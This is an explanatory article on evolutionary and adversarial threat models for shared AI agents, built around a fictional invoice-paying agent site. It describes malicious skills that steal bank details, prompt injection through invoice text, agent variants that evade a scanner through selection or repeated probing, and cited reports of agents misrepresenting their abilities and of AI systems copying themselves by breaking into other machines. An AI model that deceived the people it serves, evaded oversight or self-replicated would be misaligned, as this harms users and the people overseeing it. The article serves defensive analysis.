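# Evolutionary and adversarial threat models for AI systems, and the defences each implies

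## What a threat model is, and three sources of harm

A threat model states what could harm a system, by what means and under what limits. Engineers use it to design defences and then to judge them. The term comes from computer security, where the cause of harm is usually a person, such as a thief, a spy or a dishonest clerk. For artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers now propose selection as a second cause. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence, are easy to copy and alter. Variants that leave more copies become more common, and these can include variants that do damage nobody asked for. Defences against attackers and defences against selection overlap considerably but sometimes conflict.

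A fictional company hosts AI agents for small businesses. Any customer can copy an agent, edit it and share the result, which other customers can copy and edit in turn. One popular agent reads suppliers' invoices, asks the business owner to confirm each payment, and then pays. The company wants to keep its customers from losing money, but that goal is too vague to design from. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* has a team ask, in order, what it is building, what can go wrong, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough. It can answer the last question only by reference to what it decided could go wrong. It also has to decide which threats to leave out. According to *SSL and TLS*, a book on encrypted Internet connections, designers who never say which attacks they will ignore usually end in deadlock, trying to counter every threat they can think of.

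Whether a system counts as secure depends on the threat model, as a dispute over a 1978 protocol shows. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder designed an exchange of messages by which two parties, conventionally called Alice and Bob, prove their identities to each other. In 1995 Lowe pointed out that if Alice opens a conversation with a dishonest participant, Charlie, he can relay her messages to Bob and pass for Alice. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was annoyed by such criticism. The 1978 paper had assumed an intruder who controls only the network, whereas the threat model that Dolev and Yao published five years later counts the enemy among the participants. Lowe's attack works under the later assumption but is impossible under the earlier one. The invoice site has the same problem. If its threat model contains only outsiders trying to break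 into the servers, the site can be secure under that model while a paying customer publishes an agent that steals.

Designers can also pick the wrong threat model. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed failures in retail banking and found that designers had prepared for codebreaking and other technical attacks, while most frauds came from implementation errors and bad management.

RFC 3552, the 2003 document that set out a threat model for Internet protocols, defines a threat model as a description of an attacker's capabilities, including information and computing power, according to the wording quoted in the mailing-list thread *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*. Selection could not have a threat model under that definition because it involves no attacker, but the manifesto's broader question about what can go wrong leaves room for it. *Internet Threat Model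 Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) recounts that RFC 3552 also assumed nobody had compromised the machines at either end of a connection. An AI agent with access to a customer's bank account operates at one of those ends.

### What a customer copies

Here, a model is a trained network, usually a large language model. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. An agent is a model together with the software that uses it to carry out tasks. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call that software the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. The scaffold assembles the model's input, selects actions and enforces limits. Other researchers call it the "harness", and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

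An agent configuration is everything that makes one AI agent behave differently from another and that someone can copy. Its parts can travel separately:

- The weights are large files. Whoever holds them can duplicate them exactly, though the providers of closed models keep them on their own servers.
- An adapter is a much smaller file of additional weights, which shifts a model's behaviour without replacing the model.
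- The system prompt is the standing text that the model reads before every task, for instance an instruction to confirm each payment with the owner.
- Memory holds what the agent has saved from earlier sessions, such as the names of trusted suppliers.
- Tools connect the agent to other software, here a mailbox and a bank.
- Code runs the whole: it passes the model's requests to the right tool and turns the model's output into a usable answer.

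In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list what an AI system could pass on to its copies. Their list is nearly the same, with policies added. They want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, a group of configurations linked by descent.

Most customers on the invoice site would copy no weights. The *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025), a portable format for describing agents, represents the model as a set of parameters such as an identifier and connection details. A copied agent therefore points to the same model as its parent, or to a different model after one small edit. The parts that are copied can still be enough to give an agent its character. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose identity lies entirely in a document that includes eleven stated values and in memories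 that the software retrieves for each session. Ada's builders did not change the weights. Ren and colleagues trace the underlying idea to John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s separated a machine that constructs things from the description it works from, so that the same constructor builds a different machine if the description is copied with a change.

The real trade in agent skills resembles the fictional site fairly closely. An agent skill is a small package, typically a single text file of metadata, instructions and code, that a user adds to an agent's workspace to give it a new ability. Public registries for skills appeared in late 2025, and *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts more than two million skills across the registries and the code-hosting site GitHub. The registries don't record which skills were derived from others, so Zhu and colleagues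 wrote a program to compare skills' metadata, prose and code, and ran it on 137,470 of them. It found that 66.8% had at least one close relative in the set, and that 95.3% of the related pairs had different authors.

People mostly edit what they copy. Exact matching found 20,016 redundant entries, while the comparison that tolerates edits found 81,427. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that similar text does not prove descent, but in some pairs it is clear. One author took a security-testing skill, moved its 26 blocks of code into separate files, and left the original author's name in the header. The study shows copying with changes on a large scale, but not that any particular trait made some skills spread further than others, which selection would require. Within families of skills that share a name, 67% of the members had a better-quality relative, so poor variants evidently do not just disappear.

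### A mistake, a popular shortcut and a thief

Suppose a customer accidentally deletes the line about checking for earlier payment while tidying up the invoice agent's instructions. The agent now pays some bills twice. This is an accidental fault. Paying twice doesn't make other customers more likely to copy the agent, and those who notice the fault will choose a different one. The fault may still spread, because customers who copy the agent for other reasons copy its faults too.

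Faults are probably common in shared skills. For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and kept 31,132 for analysis after removing duplicates and some other entries. Of those kept, 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, according to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026). That percentage alone does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were deliberate.

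Suppose another customer removes the confirmation step because confirming forty payments a week is tiresome. Her version is faster, so customers who try both keep hers. The site's ranking program lists much-copied agents first, and within a few months most invoice agents on the site pay without asking. Some of them pay forged invoices. She and the customers who copied her agent wanted to save an hour a week, and the missing safeguard spread because it made the agent faster. Here the harmful trait itself helped cause the copying, whereas the double payments were copied incidentally.

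Finally, a thief copies the popular agent, adds an instruction that sends the owner's bank details to an address he controls, and publishes the result under almost the same name. This has happened with skills. In January 2026, attackers placed more than 1,200 malicious skills in OpenClaw, an agent platform, in an incident known as ClawHavoc. *SkillProbe* also cites an analysis of 98,380 skills that found two types of attacker, one that steals data and one that takes over agents.

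How a harmful variant first appears is a separate question from how it spreads. Honest customers may copy the thief's agent and edit it without reading the added line. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing security-relevant code, which need not be malicious, and followed similarity links to 6,376 related skills. Of these, 2,676 contained the same pattern as the skill they were traced from. A scanner that inspects each skill alone cannot detect such a family of related skills.

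### Chance, an opponent, and selection

Engineers have long distinguished accidental failures from deliberate attacks. Anderson and Needham gave this distinction its best-known form in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Most engineering deals with what they call Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Its parts fail and its programmers make mistakes, but nobody arranges the failures. Satan's computer is a network under an enemy's control, whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

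One of their cases involves a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work at night while the central computer was busy. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money. He then taught other criminals to do the same. The scheme was a reasonable design for Murphy's computer. Wear and scratches will hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the rest of the strip readable, so an engineer who tested thousands of damaged cards would have found nothing alarming. The criminal could cause this rare failure whenever he wanted. Average failure rates are the right measure for accidental faults, but they are close to useless when an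 attacker can choose which failure occurs.

Such errors can stay hidden for years. Anderson and Needham report that the flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and that Lowe's attack on Needham's own protocol took seventeen years to find. They recommend that designers state their goals and starting assumptions explicitly. The contrast between an attacker and Murphy shows why selection is hard to classify.

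Suppose the company scans every shared agent for instructions to skip confirmation and deletes the agents it catches. Customers keep making honest mistakes, and these don't get harder to find over time. The thief tests drafts against the scanner until one passes, then publishes it.

A few of the quick agents happen to word the shortcut differently, perhaps as an instruction to treat known suppliers as already confirmed. The scanner misses these, so they stay on the site while the others are removed. Customers looking for a quick agent copy what they find, which now uses the wording that the scanner misses, and after a few rounds nearly all the quick agents on the site get past it. Possibly no customer knows that there is a scanner. Selection has no purpose, so it is not an opponent in Anderson and Needham's sense. Yet the defence has made the variants it misses more common, which chance does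 not do.

Antibiotic resistance follows the same pattern, and biologists who apply it to AI state it as a general rule. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. This rule omits two conditions. A variant that evades the scanner has to exist before anyone can copy it, and it has to remain worth copying. If the only wordings that got past the scanner also made the agent slow, customers would drop them.

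Skill registries offer a little related evidence. *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns of survivorship bias in its sample, because platforms and users have probably removed many of the malicious skills they detected. The malicious skills that remain are therefore disproportionately ones that detection missed. This is only the filtering half of the process, and the study did not measure whether anyone then copied the surviving skills.

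Defences against an opponent may also help against selection. Anderson and Needham hoped that practice against a malicious computer would help with ordinary ones, and a scanner good enough to stop the thief would presumably stop the lucky rewording too. Selection should still be treated separately, because a company that thinks only of opponents will look for a culprit. It can close the thief's account and delete his agent. But if it closes the account of the customer who removed the confirmation step, other people still have hundreds of copies, and the ranking program keeps recommending them.

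### Where the two framings come from

AI safety took the idea of an adversary from computer security, along with the types of intruder and the methods of proof that the bank and the Needham–Schroeder protocol illustrate. It took the idea of selection from evolutionary biology and from artificial life, a field that studies populations of programs that copy themselves and change. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues at length that selection applies to AI. It describes imagined companies that adapt agents to their own needs, some of them replacing the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The less constrained agents have more options and do better, and competitors copy them. In this account, selfish behaviour can become common without anyone designing it. Hendrycks labels the story speculative and hypothetical, and his argument from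 competitive pressure is not backed by measurements of an actual population of agents.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher) wrote in *PNAS* in April 2026 about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control gradually weakens. The invoice site has features of both, since the company can delete any agent but its customers decide what to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, they write, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. The support for this claim comes from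 biology and decades of experiments with digital organisms.

Researchers dispute how soon any of this applies to deployed AI. In "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. They answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in one experiment by breaking into other machines, but concede that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". For shared agents, the evidence is therefore stronger for attacks than for selection. Attackers have already planted thousands of harmful skills, while the case for selection still rests on heavy copying with changes and on what such copying has led to in other populations.

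## How selection can act on AI systems

Copying with changes supplies two of the three conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (differential reproduction). The list does not include genes, and as Hendrycks points out, Darwin's theory was already decades old when biologists recognised the role of DNA in inheritance.

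### What varies, and what a copy inherits

Variation is the easiest condition to meet. A customer on the invoice site can change an agent by editing one sentence of its prompt. Rana and Singh also list fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples), merging (combining the weights of several models into one), the creation of new tools, and changes agents make to themselves. They cite Continual Harness, a system whose agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one unbroken run. Two agents that start identical can therefore differ after a week's work even if nobody has edited either.

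Heredity works differently for each part of an agent. Copies of prompts, tools and programs are normally exact. Memory passes on only if whoever copies the agent also copies its saved files, and an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Hendrycks also counts much looser resemblance as heredity, including when one AI system imitates another or when developers reuse an old design and dataset to train a new model from scratch. Under that definition, almost everything in AI meets the heredity condition.

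*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) measured descent among model weights. It mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, and drew family trees from records of which model each one came from. One tree starts with an IBM language model that has eighteen direct children. Five are fine-tunes and the other thirteen are quantizations, which are compressed copies with less precise weights. Only two of the eighteen had children, but the tree reaches 147 models over five generations.

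Laufer and colleagues then compared the models' metadata, such as labels for licence, language and task. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as heredity requires. Oddly, two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than a fine-tune and its parent. If changes were rare and random, siblings would usually change in different ways and so resemble their parent more than each other. Apparently people who adapt models tend to make the same changes, such as moving to more permissive licences and dropping languages other than English. These labels are only weak evidence about behaviour, since someone can change a model's licence without changing its weights.

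Engineers already deliberately create all three conditions in the software around a model. *DarwinX* (2026) keeps an archive of variants of a coding agent's harness and applies a selection rule to decide which variants to build on. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) does something similar with the programs that manage an agent's memory. Each generation inherits the design of the memory, not the stored memories. The search takes both accuracy and running cost into account, and keeps designs that cost little to run as starting points for later ones.

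Training a single model does not meet the conditions for selection in the same way. It repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, so there is no population of competing variants in which some leave more copies than others. This is closer to the development of one organism. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats language models as evolving organisms, but it applies selection only between lineages of models, and only under explicit assumptions about heredity and variation.

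Of the conditions for selection, differential reproduction has the thinnest evidence from shared agents and models. Family trees of models on Hugging Face vary widely in size, so some models clearly leave more descendants than others. That alone does not show selection, because the difference may come from traits that descendants do not inherit. A model may have many descendants because a famous company released it or because it came out early.

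Lewontin's third condition may be too strict in one respect. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve when its members survive at different rates but never reproduce. If the invoice company deletes slow agents for a month and nobody copies any agents, the remaining agents will still be faster on average. But without copying, selection can only remove existing variants and can't produce the explosive growth that worries biologists.

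### Fitness is not the developer's objective

Fitness is the number of copies a variant is expected to leave in a given environment. A developer's objective is what the developer hopes the system will do. For ordinary products the two often coincide, because people copy what works. But Hendrycks notes that a product can also be adopted because it appears useful. An invoice agent that writes a neat, confident summary after every batch of payments may spread faster than one that makes fewer errors but reports them clumsily, because customers see every summary and only occasionally discover an error.

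The same variant can also be fit in one environment and unfit in another. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) is a theoretical study of agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. When an agent enters an environment that sometimes rewards good conduct, one of the policies in the study disappears at the first situation that calls for such conduct. A claim such as "careless agents are fitter" is therefore incomplete without a specified environment.

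Over many rounds of copying, a type of agent that leaves more copies on average can still die out. Suppose a quick invoice agent leaves three copies in a normal month but none in a month when a wave of forged invoices hits the whole site, which happens one month in ten. It averages 2.7 copies a month, while a cautious agent leaves 1.5 every month, but the first wave of forgeries wipes out the quick agents.

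Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give the general form of this. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage's long-run success depends on the average logarithm of its growth. In their model each individual chooses between two actions. Action a succeeds with probability p, action b succeeds whenever a fails, and an individual that chose wrongly leaves no offspring while one that chose rightly leaves m. If a fraction f of the lineage chooses a, its growth rate is

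log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage's long-run growth is highest when f, the share of its members taking an action, equals p, the probability that the action works. If one action works 90% of the time, the lineage does best when 90% of its members take it and 10% take the other. A lineage in which everyone takes the better action dies out the first time it fails. This result depends on every member facing the same event at once. If forgeries struck one business at a time, the simple average of outcomes would be a good guide to growth.

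### One round of copying, with numbers

For a single round the arithmetic is simple. Let p(i) be the share of variant i in the population and w(i) its fitness. An agent that stays in use counts as one of its own copies. Average fitness, written w̄, is the sum of p(i)w(i) over all the variants. The share of variant i in the next round is then

p′(i) = p(i)w(i) / w̄

This is the replicator update. A variant's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below.

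Two invoice prompts start out equally common. The first skips a safety check on 10% of payments and leaves one copy. The second skips it on 30% of payments and leaves three. Average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The first prompt's share becomes 0.5 × 1 / 2, or 25%, and the second's becomes 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 75%. The average skip rate among agents on the site therefore rises from 20% to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%.

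The mixture of the two prompts has changed, but the wording of each is the same. An engineer who tested each prompt before and after the change would get identical results and might reasonably conclude that nothing had happened.

If the numbers of copies stay the same, the average reaches 28% after the second round and a little over 29% after the third. It can't pass 30% unless somebody writes a new prompt, because selection between the existing two can at most make the worse one universal.

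The Price equation, named after George Price, covers the more general case in which copies may differ from their parents. Let z be any trait that someone can measure, here the rate of skipped checks, and let Δz be the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its copies. The change in the population's average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if the variants with more of the trait leave more copies. In the example it is 0.1, and dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives 0.05, the five percentage points by which the average rose. The second term, called transmission, is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. It is zero in the example because the copies are exact.

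The transmission term need not be zero. Suppose customers who copy the second prompt notice how often it skips the check and tighten it, so that their copies skip only 20% of the time. Selection still adds 5 points to the site's average, but transmission subtracts 7.5, so the average falls to 17.5%. The site has become safer even though the worse prompt has tripled in number, because people repaired the prompt as they copied it. Changes made during copying can also make the site less safe. If everyone who copies an agent deletes the same tiresome safeguard, that safeguard will vanish from the site even if all agents are equally popular.

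In the Hugging Face data, Laufer and colleagues measured how child models differ from their parents, which is the transmission term. They suggest that the drift towards permissive licences and English reflects pressure from the environment. It may, but the same drift could appear even if models with permissive licences left no more descendants than the others.

The Price equation does not distinguish a trait that causes copying from one that is merely correlated with it. If the most copied agent happens to pay some bills twice, the covariance between double payment and copying is positive, and the average rate of double payment rises.

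The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so with exact copying, average fitness rises by the variance divided by w̄. For the two prompts, that is a rise of 1/2, from 2 to 2.5. This is one version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which Hendrycks cites. A population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness, so a site where all the agents are nearly identical can hardly evolve until someone introduces a difference.

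### Parts that cross between lineages

So far every agent has had one parent. Suppose a travel-booking agent on the same site has a good tool for converting currencies, and a customer adds that tool to her invoice agent. The two agents have no common ancestor. Her agent now inherits the currency tool from the travel-booking agent and everything else from an invoice agent. Biologists call this mixing of material from different parents recombination, and programmers who write evolutionary algorithms call it crossover.

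Nearly every part of an agent configuration can move this way. People can paste a paragraph from one system prompt into another, install a skill, or attach an adapter to a model that already has a different fine-tune. They can also merge the weights of two or more models. A merged model has more than one parent, so model families on Hugging Face are not trees if they include merges, and Laufer and colleagues had to leave merges out when they measured family resemblance.

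A bacterium can acquire a resistance gene from a quite different lineage, so it does not have to wait for the right mutation to occur in its own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a summary of the *PNAS* article on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, compares AI systems to bacteria in this respect. It adds that a large language model might predict what function it needs in order to copy itself and survive, which no bacterium can do, and then look for code that provides it. This is a conjecture, and the summary gives no example of it happening.

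Recombination lets improvements accumulate faster. Suppose an invoice agent needs two unrelated improvements to be fast, and each arises by accident in one copy out of a thousand. Both will arise in the same copy about once in a million. Without recombination, a lineage usually has to acquire the improvements one after the other, but with it, a customer who has seen each improvement in a different agent can combine them in an afternoon.

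Recombination also gives each part a fitness of its own. The line that tells an agent to treat known suppliers as already confirmed might begin in one family of invoice agents. People who find it useful might then copy it into agents that order stock or pay wages, where it would survive even if the company deleted the original family. A record of each agent's main parent would not show where the line went.

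A part that is harmless in one agent can also be dangerous in another. For example, a payment tool may do no checking because its author wrote it for an agent that always asks the owner first. Someone then installs it in an agent that never asks. Neither author made a mistake, and a test of either original agent would have found nothing wrong. Combinations like this will often fail to work and customers will discard them, so the ones that cause trouble are those that work well enough to keep.

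### Inherited learning and deliberate design

An AI agent can pass on what it has learned, whereas an animal's genes generally don't carry what it learned or built up during its life. If an invoice agent spends a month finding out which suppliers send duplicate bills and saves the list in its memory, everyone who copies the agent with its memory gets the list at once. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this as one reason why AI could evolve faster than organisms. The other is that AI systems could improve by design, without waiting for useful changes to arise by chance.

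Lo and Zhao turned both reasons into a mathematical model that compares three populations after a change in the environment has made the old behaviour unsuitable. In the first, which they call Darwinian, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection acts on it. In the second, which they call Lamarckian, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the third, which they call agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, the third population adapts fastest and the first slowest.

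The Darwinian population is slow because selection can only spread a behaviour that some agent already has. Under the replicator update, a variant that leaves three copies for every one that the others leave gains on them by a factor of three each round. If it starts as one agent in a hundred, it makes up more than half the population after five rounds. If it starts as one in a million, this takes thirteen rounds, and if no agent has the behaviour, it never spreads. Learning removes this dependence because agents that lack the behaviour can move towards it themselves, and their copies start from where they stopped.

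Generating more variants always helps in Lo and Zhao's model, but how much depends on the problem. For the easiest problems, the gain in speed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from ten to a hundred adds about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. For hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. The model has only two actions and two states, and it gives no estimate of how long this would take for a real system.

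In real systems, language models already write many of the variants. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent AI systems, the most common method of improvement is to have a language model reflect on what went wrong and propose a specific change. A random edit to a prompt usually produces nonsense or has no effect, but a language model that has read a record of failed payments can suggest a sentence that would have prevented them. The survey also notes that the same model often both proposes and judges the changes, which is a weakness because a blind spot that produces a bad variant can also get it approved.

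Agents can change under competition without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent changed its own behaviour, so the deception could appear without any agent leaving more copies than another. Selection would occur if other people then copied the winners.

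### Breeders and ecosystems

In the breeder scenario of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, humans set the selection criteria and control the copying, as a dairy farmer does when he keeps calves from the cows that give the most milk. *DarwinX* is a software example, because its makers chose what counts as a good coding agent and only their program copies agents in the archive. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria or controls the copying, and variants spread if they happen to do well in an open environment, as weeds do. A program that copied itself from machine to machine and lasted wherever no one removed it would be a clear example.

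Much of what exists now falls between the two, because different parties can do different jobs. On Hugging Face, thousands of people make copies for their own reasons and no one sets a common criterion, but the platform can still delete models. On the invoice site, the company also influences the criterion through its ranking program, perhaps without meaning to. Rana and Singh's list of selection pressures covers the same range. A breeder can choose benchmarks and rewards. Engagement and market performance depend on what large numbers of customers do, while survival and evasion don't require anyone to choose.

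Even a breeder who controls both jobs selects on what he can measure. Lo and Zhao extend their model to a case where the agents evaluate their variants against a slightly wrong target. Measured performance keeps improving while the behaviour settles on the wrong answer, and generating more variants makes this happen sooner. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Researchers disagree about how far control over copying makes breeding safe, and Müller and colleagues believe that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. For ecosystem scenarios, they propose restricting replication itself, according to their article's abstract as reprinted by The Living Library.

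### A market that bred bad arithmetic

Most arguments about selection in AI have been theoretical. Pilgrim and colleagues built and observed a small population of AI agents that met all three conditions.

Each run had twenty agents and lasted twenty-five rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, all twenty received the same problem, of the form (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers every time. They had to submit a number, with no calculator and no memory of earlier rounds. Nobody told them that they were in a market, how it paid, or whether their answers were right.

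An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but paid one unit for every token it produced. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the experimenters' program removed it. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The instruction allowed Sonnet to add or remove sentences and constraints, but did not mention accuracy, cost or profit. A new agent then started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

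In the market that fined errors, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money in the long run, and it went bankrupt if it got its first three problems wrong. In the market that charged for tokens, it had to use no more than 100 tokens a round. The initial agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens a round, which would bankrupt them in the fifth round if they had to pay for tokens.

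Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. In the accuracy market, where errors brought fines, average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. In the token market, where tokens cost money, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10% and token use fell from 309 to 160. No run of the token market ended with higher accuracy or token use than any run of the accuracy market.

The token market removed agents that wrote a lot. These were mostly the agents that got the sums right, because a language model without a calculator gets long multiplications right by writing out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The covariance term of the Price equation was therefore negative for accuracy, even though nothing in the market penalised correct answers.

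By the last rounds, agents in the accuracy market had instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about which market it was serving. It produced both talkative and silent prompts, and the difference between the markets came from selection.

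Some of this could have come from the rewriting. A language model that repeatedly rewrites a prompt may tend to make it longer or more careful, which would change the population even if every agent were equally likely to be copied. In an earlier study, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game over ten generations and found that agents built on one model cooperated more than those built on another. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the study's design could not rule out this kind of bias in how new strategies were written.

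Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, their program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents also picked at random. The markets replaced at most two agents per round on average. The neutral condition keeps variation and heredity but removes differential reproduction, except by chance, so it isolates the transmission term of the Price equation.

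In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use from 310 to 383. With ten runs, neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117 and p = 0.129), though a real but modest drift towards more careful prompts remains possible. This strengthens the token market result, because rewriting alone, if it had any effect, raised accuracy, while the market lowered it to 10%. The market and neutral conditions differed significantly in both accuracy (p = 0.005) and token use (p = 0.002).

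The results from the accuracy market call for more caution. Accuracy there rose by 57 points, from 37% to 94%, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The market's final accuracy was still significantly higher than the neutral condition's, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.041). Its token use was not significantly higher (443 against 383). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave the rise in token use in the accuracy market unexplained.

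Family histories support the same conclusion. In eight of the ten token runs, but none of the neutral runs, all twenty agents at the end descended from a single one of the original twenty. But the neutral runs also lost most of their founding lineages, keeping an average of 6.7 out of twenty, because some agents were randomly removed before they had been copied. So if one family of agents takes over a real platform, that alone is poor evidence that its members had any advantage.

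The token market was probably still evolving when it ended. In the last round, its average agent still used 160 tokens and so lost 60 units, a rate that would bankrupt a new agent after seventeen rounds. More rounds might have produced even shorter answers, though accuracy could not have fallen much further.

The experiment shows that selection can produce a harmful trait that nobody chose, in agents that could not have been scheming because they had no information about which behaviour was profitable. It provides much less evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot before the main runs. Their program also removed bankrupt agents and made profitable ones parents, so the researchers controlled copying as a breeder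 would, although they never asked for bad arithmetic. They describe the setup as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness.

The customers are the least realistic part of the token market. They paid 100 units for every answer, even at the end, when nine in ten were wrong. A real business buying arithmetic would soon check a few sums and switch suppliers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this for work that buyers verify, and expect the danger where buyers can't or don't. Invoice payments are somewhere in between, since an owner will notice a missing thousand pounds but may not notice for months that her agent has stopped checking who sent the bill.

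## What it means to assume a deliberate adversary

The thief on the invoice site wants other people's money and changes his approach whenever the company changes its defences, whereas nobody in the token market wanted wrong sums. To plan against him, the company has to state what he wants, what he knows, what he can access and how much he can spend.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to disable a system, make it do the wrong thing, extract private information, or get round the owner's limits on its use. A competitor who wants the invoice site offline and a thief who wants bank details might break in by the same route, but spare servers would help only against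 the competitor.

An attacker's knowledge can range from everything about a system, including its training data and defences (a white-box attack), to almost nothing except the outputs it returns for his inputs (a black-box attack). The thief can read the popular agent's prompt and code, as any customer can, but he learns about the company's scanner only by submitting agents and seeing which ones it rejects.

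Access covers whatever the attacker can use or change. Some attackers control part of the training data or can alter a model's weights, while many can only send queries. Agents also give access to people who have no account. When an agent reads a supplier's invoice, its language model receives the invoice in the same stream of text as its instructions, so a sentence in the invoice can work as an instruction.

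*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale for budgets, taken from an earlier report by RAND, a research organisation.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunist | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
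| Leading state-sponsored group | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operation of a leading state | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders on the same level as crime syndicates, judging that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. Some attacks need hardly any budget. The experts the team consulted thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes.

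### An opponent who knows the defence

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who knows the defence and chooses an attack in response to it. Suppose the invoice site's scanner catches 99% of harmful agents. If those agents are all harmful by accident, the scanner will probably catch a similar share next month.

The thief can keep trying. If each new draft has an independent 1% chance of passing, he has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. He needs only one, because he can then publish that draft as often as he likes. The scanner then catches none of his agents, although its 99% catch rate was accurate for the mixture of harmful agents on which the company measured it.

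This is the reason for worst-case analysis, which judges a defence by the greatest loss that an attacker with a stated goal, knowledge, access and budget could cause. The analysis has to limit the attacker, since one who can do anything defeats every defence. The limits also suggest what a defender could change. For example, if the site accepts only ten submissions a month from each account, the thief's chance of success in a month falls to just under 10%, unless he opens more accounts.

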